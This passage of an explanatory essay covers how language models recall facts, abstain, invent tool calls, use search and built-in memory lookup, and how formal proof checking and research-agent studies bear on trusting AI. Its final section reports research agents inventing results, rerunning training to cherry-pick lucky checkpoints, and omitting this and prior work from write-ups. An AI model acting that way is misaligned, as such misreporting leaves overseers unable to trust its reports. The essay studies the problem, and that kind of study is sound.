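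The results on factual questions look better than they are, because those questions have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, and all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would therefore score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% might mean that it had learned to recognise impossible questions, or that it would also refuse answerable factual questions, such as what the capital of Poland is.

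### Invented tool calls

Models that work as agents call external programs, known as tools, and sometimes they call tools that do not exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests, such as finding the current time in Park Forest Village, that each needed one of 296 tools. In one version, the prompt supplied no tools, and in another it supplied only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should always have replied that it couldn't do the task. Because the prompt shows which tools are available, the test measures whether a model admits its limits, not what it can recall.

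With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 34.8% of the requests before reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks and 90.2% afterward. The failure rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause.

The model had not simply become worse at following instructions either. After the tool-use training, its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, and its score on a separate test of ordinary tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

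To test whether thinking was responsible, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool-use training with the same data, reward and settings, but had the model call tools without thinking first.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failures, no tools | Failures, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
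| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

They attribute the increase more to the thinking step than to reinforcement learning in general. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning itself can make a model less reliable. But the reward of the model that thought rose by 0.23 during training, compared with 0.06 for the other model. Any training that raised the reward that much might have made the model call tools just as readily. A fairer comparison would use an earlier version of the thinking model, saved when its reward was 0.28, the same as the other model's.

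Turning thinking on and off in the same trained model avoids this problem, and the effect was mostly smaller when measured this way. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% when thinking was on. With no tools, it rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. For the larger Qwen3-32B, both increases were about 4 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues also compared the internal signals of the model they had trained on mathematics with those of the original model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. This shows that training on one subject can change how a model processes another, but not that the change caused the invented tool calls.

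Telling the model to use only tools that the prompt provided hardly helped, and it still failed on 87.5% of the requests when it had no tools. Further training on pairs of honest and invented replies lowered that to 55.8%, but cut its reward on ordinary tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but testing two methods isn't enough to show that. They didn't try adding impossible requests to the reinforcement learning, which Shi and colleagues had done successfully with mathematics.

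### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve recall directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without any thinking, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't raise their test scores by memorising the training answers.

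| Accuracy, before → after | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was 27%, or about 36% without SimpleQA. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less, raising Qwen's score on Natural Questions only to 23.7%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models made little difference. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so the benefit was not limited to small models.

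The training mainly made stored facts easier to produce. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed, so the original models could already produce most of these answers, but rarely did so on any single attempt.

Yang and colleagues also looked at questions the original models had got wrong, and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 further attempts. Training corrected about 84% of the questions where the right answer appeared at least 65 times, and about 52% of those where it appeared 9 to 16 times. Even where the right answer never appeared, training corrected 6% to 13% of the questions.

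The most useful training questions were those the models had seemed unable to answer. Questions with no right answer in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on the same number of questions that the models usually got right produced only 31%. During training, the model tries the hard questions repeatedly. Occasionally it gets one right, and the reward makes that answer more likely next time.

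This process needs at least a few right answers to reward, which probably explains why SimpleQA scores barely changed. The models started at about 4% to 5%, and models of this size have probably never stored most of the facts SimpleQA tests.

The results also depend on which answers are rewarded. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches to the reference answer, which left many correct answers unrewarded, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose only to 32.1%. It reached 46.4% when another model judged whether the meaning was right.

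None of these rewards gave credit for abstaining, so the training may also have made the models more likely to guess. The main results are accuracy scores, which would not show an increase in wrong answers to questions the models had previously declined to answer.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* describes a similar experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers. After reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose 27 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. But when another model extracted the answer from each reply before scoring, the gain was only 10 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%, so much of the apparent improvement came from tidier wording.

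By the same measure, accuracy rose by 4 points on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful thinking raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

Recall improved while the model's thinking grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. In many of the cases that training corrected, the model proposed the right answer sooner. Its mathematics score also rose, so there was no sign of a trade-off between recall and reasoning.

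### Separating the reward from the reasoning

Four of these studies trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, and the results depended on what was rewarded. When the reward counted only correct answers to solvable mathematics problems, the model almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. When some problems were unanswerable, it admitted not knowing most of the time. Rewarding correct facts improved its recall, and checking each sentence of its thinking made it more truthful. The studies used different tests and training data, but the last three results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always harm factual reliability.

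The evidence against thinking itself is weaker. It comes largely from Yin and colleagues' comparison, in which the thinking model also learned more, and from the clear increase in Qwen3-8B's failures when it had an irrelevant tool. On factual questions, thinking lowered GPT-5's error share on SimpleQA but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A model can use extra thinking to find reasons to answer or to decline, and its training probably affects which it does.

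A better experiment would train the same model four ways, with or without thinking and with or without a reward for justified abstention, and compare the versions at the same score on the training task. If thinking increased false answers even with the abstention reward, a better reward alone would not solve the problem.

The PersonQA results for o3 look like the effect of a reward that gives no credit for abstaining. o3 attempted many more questions than o1, and got more right and more wrong. But this explanation is still a guess, because OpenAI's system card doesn't describe how the company rewarded either model for declining to answer.

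## What happens when facts are looked up instead of remembered

Better rewards can make a model recall more of what it has stored or admit ignorance more often, but they can't supply a birthday it never stored. A search engine can supply that birthday, which suggests a different design: a compact model reads, plans and reasons, and looks up facts in an external store such as the web, a company's files or a database. An editor can correct an entry in the store without retraining the model, and a reader can trace an answer to its source.

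The OLMo-2 model that lost many of its stored facts could still answer questions from a page in its prompt, which supports this design. Search also works very well on simple questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly with web search. Without search, GPT-5's scores with thinking on have ranged from 41% to 49%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so 95% is close to the highest possible score.

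SimpleQA consists of questions about single facts, which web pages often state outright. Search helps less when a question needs several facts, or when it isn't obvious what to look for.

### Deciding to search and writing the query

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. The simplest versions search every time, using the user's own words. In more flexible versions the model controls the search, and the process has six steps:

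1. Decide whether to search.
2. Write a query.
3. Rank the documents that match it and select some.
4. Read them.
5. Write an answer.
6. Cite the documents that support it.

The first step depends on calibration. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs p points and a search costs c points. If the model is right with probability q from memory and r after searching, then a search is worthwhile when:

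(r − q) × (1 + p) > c

If r is 95%, a wrong answer loses one point and each search deducts a tenth of a point, the model should search unless its confidence in its answer is above 90%. A model that is 95% confident but right only half the time will skip searches it needs. Jackson and colleagues point out that poor calibration also leads to unnecessary searches. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which recalled relatively few facts but often declined to guess, may be particularly suited to working with tools.

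Models seem worst at recognizing what they don't know when the subject is real but obscure. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that the team had invented, and others were about real works by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. If a model uses the same estimate of uncertainty to decide when to search, it will tend not to search for real but obscure subjects, where searching is most useful.

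Writing a search query takes background knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A model that hasn't learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. The search engine will then return pages about something else, and the model may summarise them accurately without detecting that it misread the question.

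This example from a chat application does not show how often such mistakes happen. The model could also have searched for "MCP" alone first and found the usual meaning. That would take one extra search, but the model would have to treat its expansion of the acronym as a guess.

Knowledge can also shorten a search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a question about the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model that remembers that David Chase created the series can go straight to a list of his films, where it will find *Grave of the Vampire*. A model that doesn't remember has to find his name first, which adds a step where it can make a mistake.

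### Ranking, reading and citing

Many systems rank passages by converting the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and measuring how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector for the query and d the vector for the passage. A similarity near 1 means that the two texts are probably about the same thing, but the passage may still be false. A page with the wrong founding date for a town can match the query just as well as one with the right date, so which source to trust has to be judged some other way.

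Selecting only part of a source can also leave out the evidence. SAFE, an older fact-checking program, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues warn that it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because the extract is ambiguous. Their own program fetches full documents but keeps only the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words.

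Even with the right document in the prompt, a model may add things the document doesn't contain. The Grounding part of the FACTS suite tests this by giving models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and asking for long answers that use only the document. Its questions avoid mathematics and expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 36%.

Skill at reading faithfully seems to have little to do with memory. Gemini 3 Pro got 76% of the closed-book questions in FACTS Parametric right and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 31%, but on Grounding they scored 69% and 70%. A compact model could therefore plausibly read as faithfully as a large one.

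A citation can be correct in every detail and still fail to support the claim. Fan and colleagues found a model citing the SimpleQA paper as evidence that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model gave the paper's details correctly, but SimpleQA's creators required answers that would not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper is real will miss the error.

### Recall and search scores side by side

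Google's researchers tested 15 models on FACTS Parametric and on FACTS Search, which has 1,884 questions. All the models used the same search engine, Brave, so differences in their scores come from how they used it. The wrong-answer rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Right, closed-book | Right, with search | Wrong, with search | Searches per question |
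|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 4.0 |

The first two columns don't show how much search helped, because they use different questions. The team kept a Parametric question only if five open models had all failed it, and a Search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed it without search. Many Search questions also need several steps, such as finding and adding three boxers' birth years. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have gained from searching even though its two scores are nearly equal.

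How many obscure facts a model remembers is a poor guide to how well it searches. Across all 15 models, the closed-book scores range from 16% to 76%, but the search scores range only from 60% to 84%. GPT-5 mini got about a fifth as many closed-book answers right as Gemini 3 Pro, but with search it got four-fifths as many right and made slightly fewer errors. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, and it drops to about 0.3 when Gemini 3 Pro is excluded.

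However, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at both, and it searched less than the other leading models. Its knowledge may have helped it write better queries. But GPT-4.1 searched even less, 3.2 times per question, and got only 65% right, so searching less doesn't by itself indicate skill.

About half of the questions in FACTS Search replace a name with a description, so "the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available when the FACTS team wrote these questions answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. That gain of 8 percentage points is small compared with SimpleQA, where search roughly doubles a model's score. Newer models do much better on FACTS Search as a whole, which suggests that the earlier models lacked skill in planning searches rather than access to the pages they needed.

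### Longer answers with citations

HalluHard is closer to how people use models for serious work. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, for up to three turns in total. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

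Outside programming, an automated checker splits the answers into claims and searches for the cited sources. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail, which differs from both definitions used so far. For programming, it is the share of answers that contain an invented package, import or function, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`.

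Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
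| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models overall and halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming. Neither increase is large enough to show that search made the models worse. The increase for Opus 4.5 is about 20 of 600 answers, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The increase for GPT-5.2 is 2.1 points. Changing that model's thinking effort without search moved its rate on legal cases by more than that, and in no consistent direction, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The two results do show that search sometimes brings no clear benefit.

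An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false. Without search, a model has to remember both the fact and a document that states it, so a high rate partly reflects poor memory for references. For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately, and a claim can fail in both ways:

| Share of claims, research questions | Source wrong or missing | Content not supported |
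|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search almost solved the problem of invented references. With search, GPT-5.2 gave a bad reference for only 6.4% of its claims. But for about another 46%, it cited a real source that did not support what it wrote, which brought the share of claims with one problem or the other to 52.6%.

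Part of the trouble was that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. They could read a title and perhaps a summary, and then had to fill in the details. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, the lower rate for Opus 4.5 comes partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might prefer the harder ones.

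### When the text and the memory disagree

Retrieved text can conflict with what a model remembers. In the question about G. F. Watts and Ellen Terry, for example, the model might remember that Terry was born in 1847 but find a page that gives 1848. If it uses the page's date, it will calculate an age gap of 31 years instead of 30. A model that always follows retrieved text will repeat any errors in it, but searching doesn't help a model that always follows its memory.

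How a model should handle a conflict between its memory and a retrieved page depends on the kind of fact. For this year's tax rates, a recent official page should override the model's memory, which may be years out of date. For a nineteenth-century birth date, the model should look for a second source, ideally a birth record. Telling these cases apart takes general knowledge about which facts change, who records them and which websites copy from one another. A model with no stored facts would not detect a conflict and would accept 1848 unless another page contradicted it.

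FACTS Grounding doesn't test this kind of judgement, because it instructs the model to use only the document. That restriction is right for summarising a contract, but a model could get full marks while repeating a document's mistakes.

The conflicting text may also be the model's own. By the second turn of a HalluHard conversation, the prompt contains the model's first answer, including any mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. For the three kinds of question that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as conversations went on. In programming they tended to fall, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as requests to fix one function.

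### What it costs to check every statement

One remedy would be to look up every factual statement before showing it to the user. Two postgraduate students checked ten HalluHard answers to research questions by hand, covering about 120 claims. This took them around ten hours, or up to five minutes per claim, because they had to understand each paper before judging whether it supported the claim. They agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about content.

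The automated checker is much cheaper. Its searches for the same ten answers cost about $0.11, although the model that reads the results costs more than that. It can run up to five search rounds per claim, so an answer with 12 claims could need 60 rounds. Even FACTS Search questions, which need only a short answer, took three to five searches each.

The checker matched the students' agreed verdicts 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. At the lower rate, it would misjudge one or two claims in a typical answer of 12. It is still useful for finding claims that need a second look, but it doesn't give the certainty of checking a solution by substituting it back into an equation.

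Checking the final answer also comes late. Models recall facts while they think, and Gekhman and colleagues found signs that false recalled facts lead to wrong answers. To prevent this, a system would have to look up intermediate facts before the model builds on them. Verifying all of them would be slow, so in practice the model has to choose which to check, and that choice again depends on calibration.

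### Building the store into the model

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks things up inside the network instead of on the web. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced it, argues that language models have no dedicated way to look up knowledge, so they have to imitate recall through computation. For example, a model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales" by gradually combining the words over several layers. At the third layer, its internal signal still represents only Wales, the European country. A table with an entry for the whole phrase could identify her in one step.

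*Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes the procedure, which the model repeats for every token it reads or writes:

1. Merge tokens that differ only in form, such as capital and small letters.
2. Take the short phrases that end at the current token, for instance the last two and the last three tokens.
3. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each phrase into row numbers in several large tables.
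4. Fetch those rows, which hold numbers that training has set, and join them into one memory vector.
5. Compare the memory with the model's current internal signal to calculate a gate, which controls how much of the memory to use.

In DeepSeek's current version, the last operation is then:

new signal = old signal + gate × retrieved value

The gate matters because a phrase can mean different things in different places. The gate suppresses a memory that doesn't fit the surrounding text, and it opens for multi-word names and set phrases. This settles some conflicts between memory and context automatically, but because the gate tests only whether a memory fits the context, it can let through a false memory that fits.

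DeepSeek has used Engram in a full-scale model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, divided between two layers near the start and the middle of the network. Each of the two modules uses phrases of two, three and four tokens, with eight tables for each length and about 16 million rows in each table. A row has 256 numbers, so the total is:

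2 × 3 × 8 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 196 billion

For each token, the model reads one row from each of the 48 tables, or about 12,000 numbers out of 196 billion. Adding rows therefore increases what the model can store with almost no extra computation, much as adding experts does in a mixture-of-experts model. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can keep the tables in ordinary computer memory and fetch the rows it needs before the network reaches that layer. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) argues for storing the tables in a shared pool of cheaper memory to save scarce space on the chips that run the model.

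Unlike with web search, a model using Engram never has to decide to look something up or write a query. But the rows contain numbers that people can't read, so the model can't cite them, and an editor can't correct a wrong date by changing an entry. Unrelated phrases also sometimes share a row, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Using eight tables for each phrase length reduces the harm, since two phrases that share a row in one table usually have separate rows in the others.

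The lookup also uses only the phrase the model has just read. It should therefore help most when a question names its subject, and less when the question only describes it, as in "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" For this reason, Engram may do little about the reversal curse.

*NGM* (2026) lists several similar stores built by other teams, including one in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that also uses hashed phrases and a gate. It criticizes these designs for needing extra training and often special systems for moving data between kinds of memory. NGM's own method builds phrase vectors from the word vectors that a finished model already has. This makes the method easy to add to a model, but it can't supply facts that the model didn't learn in training.

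### Does moving facts out leave more room for reasoning?

Moving facts into a separate store could free both storage and computation in the model. Parameters that held birthdays could hold something else, and the layers previously used to identify Diana could start processing the actual question.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* proposes that Engram has the same effect as making the network deeper, because the early layers have less to do. This is plausible, given how much looped models gained on multi-step questions. The saving in computation is probably larger for a history question full of names than for an algebra problem with none.

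The most direct evidence about storage comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose model often got better at common-sense reasoning when they suppressed what it could learn about named people and places. This supports the idea that facts compete with other things for space in a model's parameters. But common-sense questions are very different from competition mathematics, and the experiment doesn't show that freeing parameters would make a model better at mathematics.

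The gain from moving facts out of a model may be limited. Roberts and colleagues found that, for a fixed training budget, the best model for code is smaller and trained on more text than the best model for factual questions. The freed capacity may therefore help reasoning less than it helped recall. When Merullo and colleagues removed narrowly used weights from a trained model, its arithmetic suffered more than its factual recall. Developers who want to move facts out will probably have to do it during training, as DeepSeek and Cohen's team did, because removing them afterwards can damage useful skills.

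### A small reasoning core or broad knowledge

Jackson and colleagues note that people in the industry disagree about how much future models will need to know. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has written of a race to build a "cognitive core", a small model that can reason and use tools but is without most encyclopedic knowledge. It would need little enough computing power to run constantly, perhaps on a laptop, and would look up whatever it lacked.

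The FACTS scores are the best evidence for this view. If memory for obscure facts were essential to searching well, GPT-5 mini would have done far worse with a search engine than it did. The Grounding scores also support this view, as do the trends over time, since small models have improved quickly at reasoning while their recall of obscure facts has hardly changed. A developer who can get good reasoning from a small model but needs more parameters for every extra fact has an obvious reason to leave the facts out.

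Jackson and colleagues argue instead that stored knowledge can compete with tools and is needed to use them well. Answering from memory saves the time and expense of a search, and knowledge of the field helps a model write better queries. They expect stored knowledge to remain a key part of a model's usefulness until small models have enough of it, and use tools well enough, for real-world work.

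The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because "knowledge" can mean either obscure facts or general background. GPT-5 mini failed questions that the test-makers had chosen for their difficulty. But it surely has the background knowledge it needs to search, such as what a boxer is, that films have writers, and that the European Medicines Agency approves drugs. None of the models in FACTS or HalluHard was a reasoning core with its general knowledge removed. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can rely on a search engine for obscure facts, but they provide little evidence about a model that also lacks the background.

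HalluHard gives some reason to doubt that a much smaller core would be enough for expert work. Even with search, about a third of the two models' claims were still unsupported, and search didn't help GPT-5.2 even on the legal questions, where general principles matter as much as particular cases. Without search, larger models in the same family had lower hallucination rates on average, at 71.8% for GPT-5, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 85.1% for GPT-5 nano. But Fan and colleagues didn't run the smaller models with search, so their results don't show whether it would have closed these gaps.

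It therefore makes sense for a model to look up facts that are obscure or likely to change, and to store in its parameters whatever it needs to understand a question and recognise an implausible answer. Much of that background is common knowledge, which takes up little space and which even small models mostly have. Terms like MCP are harder to classify because programmers use them every day but most other people don't know them. A model built for programmers should probably store what MCP means, while one built for lawyers could look it up, provided it starts by searching for the term exactly as the user typed it.

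## What the gap means for trusting AI with research

A model that reasons better than it recalls facts is safest to use when its answers can be checked without relying on its memory. In research, the available checks depend on the kind of claim. A computer can check a formal proof step by step or run a program against tests. A person can redo a calculation from its stated premises, but this doesn't show whether the premises are true. Only outside evidence can settle claims about what earlier papers found, how a material behaves or what someone did in the past.

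Most research combines reasoning with recalled facts. If a model recalls the density of copper as 8.69 grams per cubic centimetre instead of 8.96, a program that uses this figure to estimate the mass of a cable will run without errors but give an answer 3% too low.

### What a proof checker confirms

In late 2026, models showed what they can do in mathematics when a computer checks every step. On 23 November, less than four hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs by their models that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains the conjecture with two similar formulas. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the models proved that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

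Both companies also released their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Anthropic's version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

In December, Anthropic released a proof by a Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but in which lengths and angles behave much as in ordinary geometry. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, and Claude constructed an operator that doesn't.

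*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt this proof and ran it through three separately written checkers. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them, and Lean's own checker has had such a fault. The audit also confirmed that the formal theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, a broader class for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. A proof about Banach spaces could have passed all three checkers without solving the problem.

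A proof checker verifies the theorem as it is written in code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean this is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

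Someone would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false version. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Formal checking is still valuable. Three papers from the same release were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

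A committee of five experts met the same difficulty with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after it passed them. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on.

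Proof checkers don't check attribution. Lean would accept the same proof if the paper credited the wrong mathematician or nobody. The committee doesn't explain the omission. A model can know its source and leave it out. It may also be able to use a method without recalling whose it was, since Ruis and colleagues found that reasoning draws on many documents, each with a small influence.

### How errors in recalled facts add up

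Suppose a report rests on 40 recalled facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

If each fact is right 99.5% of the time, the chance that the report contains no error rises to 82%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each fact to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Proofs can have thousands of steps without this problem, because a checker finds the wrong steps and the model can try again. If a checker found every wrong item among the 40, and a second attempt also had a 98% chance of being right, only 0.04% of items would remain wrong. All 40 would then be right about 98% of the time.

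Even 98% accuracy is optimistic for obscure facts. Gemini 4 Carbon got about one in fourteen of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted wrong. At that rate, a report containing 40 facts would get them all right only 5% of the time. The test's questions are deliberately hard, so a report on a well-known subject should be more accurate.

Real errors also tend to come in groups. A model that confuses two researchers with the same name may get the employer, dates and publications of both wrong. Suppose the 40 facts fall into eight groups of five, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of a report with no errors is 0.98⁸, or 85%. The average report still contains 0.8 wrong facts, but a report with any errors has more than five on average, compared with between one and two when errors are independent. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the chance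 that all 40 facts are right could be anywhere from 20% to 98%.

Correlated errors are also harder to catch by asking again. A second model trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Not every wrong fact affects the conclusion. If only ten of the 40 matter, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Raising the reliability of all 40 facts to 99.5% would give about the same chance, but checking ten facts is much easier. Someone still has to work out which ten matter, and a reader may later reuse a wrong fact from the other 30.

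### What research agents got wrong

Poor recall does not seem to be the main reason that AI agents have struggled with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had original authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

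The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 of credit for using the model. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce every result. Most of their failures were errors of judgement. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested a few signals inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mainly responded by adding caveats.

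A helper agent also invented or misrepresented a result on five occasions. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft. A false report of an experiment is relatively easy to expose because it can be checked against the experiment's record. It is harder to tell whether an agent abandoned a promising idea too early, because there is no similarly simple record to compare that decision with.

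Two papers are a small sample. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and they knew that AI had written the submissions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, most of the failures recurred.

A model can also misreport facts that it has available. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recent human method that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. After adjustment for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

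Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Even if a method has no effect, when its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true mean. In its thinking, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

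The write-ups also barely acknowledged existing methods, even where the models' thinking showed that they had built on them. Better recall would not have corrected either problem. Knowing about SDPO was not enough to match it, either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 received its text in a separate test, but all three scored below the original result.

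*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports a more encouraging outcome. In all five runs, an agent chose its own question and produced a revised paper whose results a computer could recalculate, with no human contribution to the research. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop, but their judgment is weaker evidence than that of human specialists. One of the AI reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues used recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the original authors later rejected.

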